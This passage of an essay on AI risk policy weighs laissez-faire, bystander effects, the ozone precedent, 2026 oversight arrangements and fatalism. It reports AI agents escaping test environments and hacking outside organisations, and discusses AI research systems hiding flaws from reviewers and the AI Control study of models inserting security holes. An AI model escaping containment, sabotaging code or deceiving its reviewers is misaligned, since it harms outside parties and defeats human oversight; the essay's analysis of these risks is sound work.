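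Trusting later inventors makes sense if they will have enough time. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) writes that he would probably leave the dangers of new technology to future generations if superintelligent AI were not on the horizon, because people have handled such problems surprisingly well so far. He doubts that this will continue if AI makes new problems arrive faster. Some developers instead expect AI systems themselves to do much of the work of making AI safe.

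### Permissionless innovation

"Laissez-faire" is also a political label, which CBS News applies to President Trump's approach to AI. The political doctrine is called permissionless innovation, and its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach to policy.

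Supporting laissez-faire as a doctrine is different from passively trusting others to deal with a danger. A legislator who opposes licences for AI models may still read every incident report, while a voter who wants strict regulation may assume without looking that it already exists, and so leave the danger to others.

Thierer's default is to let innovation go ahead. In the words of The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, "problems, if they develop at all, can be addressed later." R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat, and his preference for targeted laws against specific abuses. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* summarises the role he would give government as enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning standards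 and guidelines without legal force.

For "later" to be good enough, four things have to be true:

1. Harms show early, while they are still small.
2. People can undo the harms or compensate the victims.
3. Correction comes in time.
4. Rules made before the harms appear cost more than they save.

All four are plausible for most consumer software. A faulty photo app annoys its users within days, and the maker fixes it. A licensing system that caught the fault beforehand would also have delayed thousands of harmless apps.

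Leaded petrol is a harder case because the harm that showed early was less serious than the harm found later. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. Within two years, several workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning, and public health experts were warning against spreading lead through city streets. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Researchers took until the 1970s to gather strong evidence that much lower doses were harming children's brains.

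AI's record so far gives the doctrine more support. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. These failures were alarming, but they came to light before anything much worse had happened, as someone who expects harms to show early would predict. The pattern will last only if the failures of more capable systems are just as visible.

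People can undo some harms but not others. Courts can order a company to repay money, but the refrigerant gas CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, though he thinks people will probably find one eventually. Nobody could withdraw such a recipe once it was published, just as a company cannot recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded.

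Correction may not come in time because of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol for cars went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Fast growth makes the problem worse. If the use of a product doubles every six months and a law takes three years, the product will be in 64 times as much use when the law arrives. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah legislator Doug Fiefia says that "three years is a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a proposed three-year federal block on state AI rules.

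But half of the dilemma supports the doctrine, since early regulators don't know what to fix. Winter and Bullock mention that forecasters kept predicting for more than a decade that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year, enough to multiply it ninefold in ten years. Winter and Bullock also expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate well. The European Commission's first draft of its AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots, and legislators had to add some later. Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct and actively searching for errors. For AI, that favours rules that produce information, such as a duty to report incidents, over rules that prescribe a design.

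History offers examples for both sides of the argument over whether restricting a new technology does more harm than good. A British law of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag, and Parliament kept such restrictions on light vehicles until 1896. Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

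Estimates for AI are scarce and come from interested parties. The technology trade group CCIA calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the total rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if the figure is right, a fair comparison would subtract the value of any harm the state laws would have prevented.

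Fear can also make rules more burdensome than they need to be. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that extreme rhetoric pushes policymakers towards stringent rules that could discourage or stop useful inventions. They accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI are level-headed. They count ignoring trade-offs as a sign of panic, which is a fair complaint. They also count calls for sweeping regulation, but these are a sign of panic only if the danger doesn't justify them, and whether it does is in dispute.

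The claim about the burden of early rules also depends heavily on the other three. If harms show early, can be undone and meet a prompt response, then waiting does little harm and even a mildly burdensome rule isn't worth having. If any of those conditions fails, an opponent of early rules needs separate evidence of how burdensome they would be. The doctrine is therefore a good reason not to regulate a homework app, but a poor reason not to regulate a system that could help someone design a pathogen. Thierer's exception allows early rules for such a system if the threat is concrete and near. The exception is less useful for a severe threat that is still vague, because the technology may be too entrenched to change by the time the threat is concrete enough to pass his test.

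### The seizure experiment

Unlike a political doctrine, the passive stance may have no reasons behind it. Psychologists have studied one process that could produce it.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané invited New York students to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, supposedly to spare them embarrassment. Each student sat alone in a small room. The other voices were recordings, and one of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not tell what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

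Eighty-five per cent of the students who thought that only they could hear the man went for help before his seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. When the experimenters stopped waiting after six minutes, 38 per cent of the students in the largest groups still had not reported the seizure. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané called the process diffusion of responsibility. Each student felt less duty to help, and expected less blame for not helping, because others seemed to share both.

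The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but later experiments support the basic result. In 2011, Fischer and colleagues pooled data from more than 7,700 participants and found that people are less likely to help when other bystanders are present, though this effect is weaker when the emergency is clearly dangerous.

The victim, however, cares whether anybody helps, and the 1968 figures are less discouraging on that question. If five real bystanders had each acted independently with a probability of 31 per cent, the chance of at least one of them acting would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. For two bystanders at 62 per cent, it would have been 86 per cent. Both are close to the 85 per cent for one person alone.

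Evidence from real streets is even more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. But a street fight is obvious, and onlookers can see whether anyone has stepped in. Someone who reads about a danger from AI is more like the student at the intercom, who knew that others had heard the same thing but couldn't tell whether any of them had acted.

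### The volunteer's dilemma

Rational people can also end up waiting for one another to act, as the sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his game, each of N people loses b if nobody acts. A single volunteer prevents that loss for everyone but loses c, which is less than b. A person alone would act, but someone in a group would rather another member did it.

If the members can't coordinate and all reason alike, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each of them acts with the same probability and none could do better by changing it. Let q be the probability that a given person waits. Acting costs c for certain. Waiting costs b, but only if the other N − 1 people also wait. The two options have to be equally attractive, or everyone would choose the better one, so

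c = b × q^(N−1)

and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N people wait is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If acting costs a quarter of what each person stands to lose, c/b is 0.25 and the results are as follows.

| People | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

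The chance that nobody acts rises with the size of the group. For each person to find acting and waiting equally attractive, the chance that all the others wait must be exactly 25 per cent, whatever the group's size. Disaster also requires that this person waits, so if each person waits with probability q, the probability of disaster is 0.25 × q. In a larger group each person is more likely to wait, so q gets closer to one and the probability of disaster rises towards 25 per cent.

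In laboratory experiments, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory implies, but that larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, contrary to the theory. They attributed this discrepancy to randomness in people's choices, which makes a larger group more likely to contain someone who acts anyway. The result agrees with the street footage and gives reason to doubt that dangers go unattended merely because many people know about them. But volunteering on impulse helps less with tasks that take years of skilled work than with breaking up a street fight.

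Assigning responsibility to one person reduces the chance that nobody acts to zero, without changing the payoffs. If everyone knows that the job is Anna's, she can't expect anybody else to do it, so she compares c with b and acts. The group's expected loss also falls. In the symmetric equilibrium, waiting and acting have the same expected loss, c, so a group of ten expects to lose 10c in total. When the job is Anna's, the group loses only c.

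The assignment fails if the burden of doing the job is greater for Anna than the harm she would suffer if nobody did it. If the burden is 5 and the harm is 3, the assignment works only if she faces a penalty of more than 2 for neglecting the job. If people wrongly believe that someone has been assigned the job, they are worse off than with no assignment, because everybody waits.

### How the ozone layer got a guardian

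Trusting others to solve a problem is justified when one can name them and show that they have a duty to act, the means and incentive to do so, and a record of doing it. For the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, all of these conditions came to hold over about two decades.

Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace poisonous refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. No party had a binding duty to act on the warning. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful, but it judged the evidence for itself and kept selling them. A few countries banned CFCs in most spray cans, while other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe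 seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required governments to cut CFC production on a fixed schedule, at first by half and, after later amendments, almost completely. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and DuPont could expect to profit from them. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Members restricted CFC trade with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

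Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by measuring the gases in the air, without relying on countries' own reports. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 was falling too slowly for everyone to be complying. Other researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again. In 2022, a United Nations scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that unregulated CFCs would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

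Someone who trusted others to protect the ozone layer could point to a party doing so in 2000 but not in 1980, even though things turned out well. Supporters of permissionless innovation can cite the case in their favor, since the world enjoyed decades of safer refrigeration and corrected the fault when it appeared. But the good outcome was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if industry had happened to build its products around bromine, the damage might have been catastrophic by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

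### Who is responsible for AI?

As of early December 2026, nothing comparable protected the public from AI, but several arrangements had begun. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made voluntary commitments in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to CBS News, the accord includes internal teams to monitor what the models can do, independent external audits, and a committee of each company's board to oversee the results.

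The accord names the parties, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls as its auditor, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but anyone can check her point against the text of the accord.

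CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls, and to have the board committees meet, by 31 January 2027. So there was no record yet to judge, and a company that missed a date would break no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. That prospect may give the companies some incentive to keep to it.

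Illinois has gone further on paper with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. It requires an independent audit every year, which the earlier laws in California and New York do not, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027, large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The audits start only in January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). They check a developer's compliance, which could be perfect even if the developer's safety plan were poor.

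The audits might also never happen. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. One of its sponsors published a revised outline in November 2026 that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Anyone who relies on the Illinois audits has to watch Congress until 2028.

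The European Commission comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

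Its first real test is the escape of the AI agents that summer. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about it in October, and lawyers have since disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market. The companies could challenge that reading in court. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, while a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has questioned the companies, but it has not yet shown that it can make a leading developer change anything.

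Several overlapping authorities may be better than one, provided that none of them relaxes because the others exist. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, looked at whether anyone else was acting and found that the work still needed to be done. He told reporters that Washington's failure to take meaningful steps had left the states no choice but to fill the gaps.

### Asking AI to solve the problems of AI

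Laws move slowly, and some developers hope that new technology will address risks sooner. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. It finds a wide range of views, but also a common habit of acknowledging a risk mainly to introduce a further technological solution. The sample is small, and the habit isn't a fault in itself, since some risks do have technological solutions, such as seat belts.

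The most ambitious plan of this kind came from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced that it would build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to work out how to keep much more capable systems under human control. It promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in May 2024. The idea outlived the team because the argument for it is strong. If AI speeds up the creation of dangers, human researchers working at their usual pace will fall behind, but thousands of copies of an AI researcher could keep up. People would not have to match the AI's ability either, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

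Burns and colleagues tested part of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a model about as capable as GPT-2, an early, weak language model, to label examples, and then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. With one adjustment to the training, GPT-4 performed almost as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, which is much better than the model that supplied the labels. So a weak supervisor can sometimes bring out abilities that it lacks. The method worked much less well for judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to what a human supervisor of AI would need. The experiment also didn't test a case where the stronger model had a reason to mislead its supervisor.

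The main objection is that the plan presupposes what it sets out to achieve. People can rely on an AI system's research into making AI trustworthy only if they already have grounds to trust that system, at least for this work. Suppose it produces 100 safety proposals, of which ten have a hidden flaw. If the flaws are honest mistakes, human reviewers might catch eight, leaving two among the 92 they approve. If the system chose the flaws to get past the reviewers, they might catch only two, leaving eight among 98. The reviewers would see fewer problems in the second case and could easily feel more confident. Safety proposals are also harder to check than crossword answers, because the faults in a method for controlling a more capable system may appear only when somebody runs that system.

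Supporters answer that full trust isn't necessary. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues treated GPT-4 as if it were trying to hide security holes in code. They used a weaker model that they trusted, along with a small amount of human checking, to catch these holes. Some of their methods made sabotage much harder while keeping most of GPT-4's usefulness. This answers the objection, but only as long as the weaker model and the human checkers can still recognise sabotage.

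Repeating the process raises the standard further. If each generation of AI has to make the next one safe, and each handover has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is only about 60 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that all ten succeed, each would need to be about 99.5 per cent reliable, unless developers could detect a failed handover and go back. Nielsen adds that even complete success would leave a danger, since a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm for a dictator or a doomsday cult.

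Developers who run such experiments and publish the failures are not taking the laissez-faire view, whatever their chances of success. The description fits people who have heard that AI will solve the problem but couldn't say which system will do it, who will check its work, or what anyone will do if the check fails.

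## Fatalism, or the belief that nothing can be done

A fatalist thinks that nobody can remove a danger, whereas someone who takes the laissez-faire view expects others to remove it. The fatalist therefore sets r, the share of the expected loss that our action would remove, at or near zero. That can be a sound judgement about a particular action, but it can also come from a very old mistake in reasoning.

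### The idle argument

Cicero describes the fatalist's mistake in *De Fato* (44 BC; Latin and English text at the Logic Museum). The argument is that if you are ill and fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One of these is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

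The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument that it makes action pointless. He accepted that some events, such as Socrates' death on a particular day, are fixed on their own, but held that others are fated only together with something else. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he has an opponent", since nobody can wrestle alone. In the same way, if you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, calling the doctor is as much a part of your fate as recovering.

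The mistake is to infer from "you will recover" that "you would recover even without a doctor". Suppose that 90 per cent of patients who call a doctor recover, compared with 30 per cent of similar patients who don't. Even if it was always true of each patient that they would recover, or that they wouldn't, calling a doctor still raises the chance of recovery by 60 percentage points. The value of r depends on that difference.

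Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, argued against Chrysippus that if earlier causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. This is a serious objection to the Stoic view of the world, but it doesn't make the idle argument sound, because patients who call a doctor do better even if earlier causes determine who calls one.

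Chrysippus also refused to accept fate as an excuse. In *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany by Aulus Gellius (Perseids online edition), he complains of wrongdoers who take refuge in fate as if in a shrine. A developer who says that somebody was bound to build a dangerous system is making a similar excuse, because if the system is built, it will be because developers like this one decided to build it.

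### Built anyway, harmful anyway, or too late

"Nothing can be done" about a technology may mean that people will build it whatever we do, that harm will follow whatever we do, or that it is already too late. Each claim needs different evidence and leaves different actions open.

Suppose that somebody is certain to build a powerful AI system, and that the chance of catastrophe once it exists is 10 per cent. If better safeguards would reduce that chance to 6 per cent, r is 0.4, even though nobody can stop the system from being built. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on factors such as how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

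Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that carelessness could make the danger much worse, but objects that Amodei merely asserts that good choices could make it very small. Both points can be true. In the example, safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent, but most people would find a 6 per cent chance intolerable.

Suppose instead that no safeguard works, and the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent once anyone builds the system. That would be a strong reason to stop people from building it. If a treaty lowered the chance that anyone builds it from 100 to 80 per cent, r would be 0.2. Fatalism follows only if we can change neither the chance that somebody builds the system nor the chance that harm follows.

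The claim that it is too late often treats a matter of degree as a single deadline. In *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene*, Roy Scranton argued that our civilisation is already dead and we should adapt to this. Szumer (2021), in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation*, points out that civilisations don't die in the way people do. A person is either alive or dead, whereas 4 degrees of warming would produce a very different world from 1.5 degrees. Political choices still largely determine which one we get, so preventing the third degree of warming can be worthwhile even if it is too late to prevent the first.

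### Managing the fear instead of the danger

People can also become fatalists through fear rather than argument. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, sets out the standard account, called the extended parallel process model. In this model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial, but if it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, which is whether a response would work and whether they could carry it out.

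When efficacy seems high, people try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. When the threat seems high and efficacy low, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. Witte's model therefore predicts that a frightening message can backfire if it offers no remedy. The model may also explain why the people Meier and colleagues interviewed admitted that AI posed risks but saw no point in making an effort.

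*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of a group to about the 61st percentile. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people what they could do and that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. This information therefore matters, as Witte expected, but frightening messages without it still helped a little on average. The paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

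*Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reached a less encouraging result. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, because intentions predict behaviour poorly. A stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. This is close to what Witte predicted, but very few experiments met the criteria for inclusion.

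Neither result transfers easily to AI. Most of the experiments are about health, where one person can stop smoking or use a condom and benefit directly, but no individual has a comparable remedy for a dangerous AI system. Most of the pooled studies also tested messages that leave out efficacy, rather than messages that tell people their efforts are useless, so they can't show that it is harmless to tell people they are doomed.

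### Does climate doom reduce action?

The climate scientist Michael Mann thinks that "doomism", the belief that it is too late to prevent collapse, may now do more harm than denial, and that opponents of climate action have encouraged it. Szumer cites Roy Morgan polls in which the share of Australians who thought it was too late to deal with global warming rose from 15 per cent in 2006 to 28 per cent in 2019. The polls don't show that people who hold this belief do less about climate change.

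Scranton, in *Optimism Won't Cool the Planet*, replies that fear works most of the time and that positive messages can make people complacent. He names no study, but some studies support his view. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A Cautionary Note about Messages of Hope*, had Americans read optimistic, pessimistic or neutral accounts of progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic account made readers feel less at risk than the pessimistic one did, which weakened their motivation to help.

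A much larger experiment gave mixed results. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested 11 kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any other message. But sharing a post takes seconds, and when people were given a tedious task that earned real trees for planting, none of the messages made them do more of it and several made them do less.

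*How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon et al., 2019) distinguishes doubt that humanity will act from doubt that humanity can affect the climate at all. Americans with the first kind of doubt were more likely than others to support climate policy and to be politically active, while those with the second kind were less likely. Because this was a survey, people's activity may have shaped their doubts. Still, the results suggest that pessimism discourages action mainly when people believe action wouldn't work. Mann's charge is therefore too broad if it covers everyone who expects things to go badly.

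### How fatalism can make itself true

The belief that action won't work can start out false and become true because people adopt it. Suppose ten developers can avoid a catastrophe only if at least eight of them hold back from building a certain system. One developer deciding what to do thinks each of the other nine will hold back with the same probability, independently of the rest. Avoiding the catastrophe requires at least seven of the others to hold back if this developer does, and at least eight if it goes ahead.

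| Chance that each other developer holds back | Chance of success if this one holds back | Chance of success if it goes ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 46.3% | 19.6% | 26.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 77.5% | 17.2 points |

The decision depends on the last column, which gives the chance that exactly seven of the others hold back, so that this developer's choice determines whether the catastrophe is avoided. Suppose holding back costs a developer 1 in lost business, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth 10 to it. Holding back is then worthwhile if the chance in the last column is more than 10 per cent. A developer should therefore hold back if it thinks each of the others is 70 or 90 per cent likely to do so, but not if it thinks each is 50 per cent likely to.

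With these payoffs, a developer does equally well by going ahead or holding back when it is about 54 per cent confident that the others will hold back. If every developer is less confident than that, they all go ahead, and the catastrophe they thought they couldn't prevent becomes certain. If, with the same technology, they all start out more confident and adjust as they watch one another, they can settle at about 93 per cent, where the group succeeds 97 times out of 100. Confidence doesn't reach 100 per cent because a developer who is sure the others will hold back is tempted to leave it to them, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

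Optimism alone isn't always enough. In this example, the difference never exceeds about 31 points, whatever a developer believes about the others. If winning the race were worth 5 to a developer instead of 1, it would need a difference of 50 points to justify holding back, so its best choice would be to go ahead however cooperative the others seemed. The developers would then need something that changed the payoffs, such as a penalty.

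A conditional agreement can help developers who fear holding back alone. If it takes effect only when eight developers have signed, no signatory has to hold back before then. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had such a clause, which required ratification by at least 11 governments representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. But a promise to hold back gives little reassurance if nobody can check it, and rivals have often kept technologies secret.

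### Technologies that people held back

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread a disease or a cancer gene. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared.

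Asilomar shows that researchers can pause while they work out how to proceed. It didn't stop the technology, and companies were selling insulin made with genetic engineering by the early 1980s. The researchers also had some advantages that AI developers lack. There were few laboratories, most of them relied on public money, and nobody was yet making a fortune from the work.

Restraint has lasted much longer with human reproductive cloning. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning human babies, and nobody has produced credible evidence that one has been born. It is no longer clear that the obstacle is technical, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But the bans are easier to uphold because few people want a cloned child, the procedure often fails, and infertile couples have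 better options.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided for no inspections that could have exposed it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

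Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, but President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet scientists' mistake resembles the low-confidence case in the table, because in both, each side needs a way to learn that the other has stopped.

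These cases refute the claim that nobody can ever hold a technology back. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because we more easily remember the technologies that went ahead than the ones people quietly dropped. For AI, the nearest parallel to Asilomar is a temporary pause. A permanent ban would have to withstand far stronger incentives than the ban on cloning does. Inspectors would have an easier job than in the Soviet case as long as training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide. A training method that needed far less hardware would remove that advantage.

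### How AI came to seem inevitable

Many people in the AI industry think history is irrelevant because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, is coming regardless. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this belief to well before modern AI. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

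The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in 1983, when he claimed that we could be surer of a technological singularity than of the process that would cause it. Ten years later he added that having superintelligent machines first would give such a competitive advantage that somebody would always build them. Ray Kurzweil then answered the objection that growth in every technology eventually slows. He argued that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

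Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think that AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it probably will. Nick Bostrom belongs to the second group, and relied on surveys of experts rather than a law of history. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, so the surveys may have presented an existing belief as a finding. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the coming technological future "unstoppable", is closer to the first group.

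Where a belief came from doesn't tell us whether it is true. Adams's reasoning was bad, but machines have since learned to do much of what earlier sceptics thought impossible, and someone who expects AGI today can point to that record. Critics of the accelerating curve have also made predictions that failed. Theodore Modis, who argued that such growth always levels off, once fitted a curve on which internet use would stabilise at around 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

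The fatalist argument's step from "possible" to "inevitable" is weak. Evidence that AGI is feasible, even easy, shows that people could build it, but whether they will also depends on laws, money and what they expect their rivals to do. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He thinks new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation can change where that is.

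### The argument from competition

Believers in inevitability now rely most on Vinge's point about competition. A company says that a rival will build the system if it doesn't, and a government says the same about China. This can be a good argument against stopping alone. In the table, if a developer expects only 30 per cent of the others to hold back, joining them would improve the chance of success by less than half a percentage point.

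But the argument assumes that a rival would continue at the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't benefit from the Americans' work. Followers train on the leaders' outputs, copy methods that have already worked and avoid expensive mistakes. The article calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another.

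If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects that America would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. However, delaying releases doesn't slow the development of dangerous capabilities inside a laboratory. The estimates also depend on how much Chinese progress comes from following American work, which is hard to measure from outside. They are still good enough to show that the claim "China will simply overtake us" can't be assumed without a separate argument.

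Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it weakened that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), from the news site Semafor, reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they shouldn't count on Anthropic to stop first.

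### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, many people inside the industry argued that it should be possible to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than people can understand or control them. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing AI research, including the technical tools, but they did not ask for a pause. Their request is reasonable for people who think r is low now but could be higher.

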